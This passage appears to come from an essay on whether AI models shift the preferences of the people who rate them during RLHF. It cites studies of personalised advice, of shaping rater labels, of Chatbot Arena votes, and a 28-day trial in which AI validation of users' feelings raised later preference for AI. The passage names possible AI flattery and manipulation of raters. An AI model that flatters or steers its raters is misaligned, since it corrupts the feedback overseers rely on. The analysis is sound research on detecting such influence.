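In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. Only some of them used a model that drew on personal information. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation. However, every group used an AI, so the researchers inferred the effect of repeated use from changes over time, not from a comparison with people who had used none.

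Labels can also change when preferences do not. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of play in a simple driving game with known rewards. They brought people's choices close to a particular rule by showing them extra information about each stretch or by training them to judge by that rule. Changing only the wording of the question also affected choices in some cases. A developer who sees such a shift should check the interface before concluding that raters' preferences have changed.

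These experiments make it plausible that models influence their raters, but none tests the mechanism in the two-response example. A direct test would randomly assign raters to read answers in one of two styles for several weeks, then have both groups judge the same stored pairs.

### When a change is learning

Some changes in preference are improvements, and a developer should follow them. People who have used an AI know more about it than people who have only imagined using one. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, some participants wanted to talk to a person but were given an AI. They came to rate its emotional support as highly as the participants who chose the AI had expected to rate it. A developer who held them to their first choice would be relying on their guess about the AI instead of their experience with it. Likewise, a voter who has seen better answers may be right to reject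 one that seemed acceptable a year earlier.

Carroll and colleagues accept much of this argument. Tutors and therapy chatbots are meant to change people, and a chatbot that served a user's initial preferences might reinforce unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. But they also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. Here there is a strong case for following the earlier preference, because Alice foresaw the later one and asked the assistant to resist it.

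The data do not distinguish learning from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that one can retell the story of Bob so that the influence seems desirable, without changing the mathematics. The 28-day trial has the same ambiguity. The more often the AI validated participants' feelings, the more likely they were to choose an AI at the end, and the odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in validation. Participants may have discovered that the AI was supportive or responded to flattery.

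A developer can at least avoid making the choice by default if it keeps a reward model fitted to the earliest labels and scores each new policy with both that model and the current one. If both scores improve, the developer can adopt the policy without deciding which preferences count. This is a looser version of ParetoUD, since it checks only two of the many preferences that raters might come to hold. In the two-response example, the models would rank A and B differently, and the developer would have to find out why.

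Recruiting new raters would be of limited help, because they too have used AI. On Chatbot Arena, voters who arrived later judged the same pair of models more harshly from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Labels from people who have not yet seen the model's answers are easiest to get at the start of collection, and the developer can't recreate them later.
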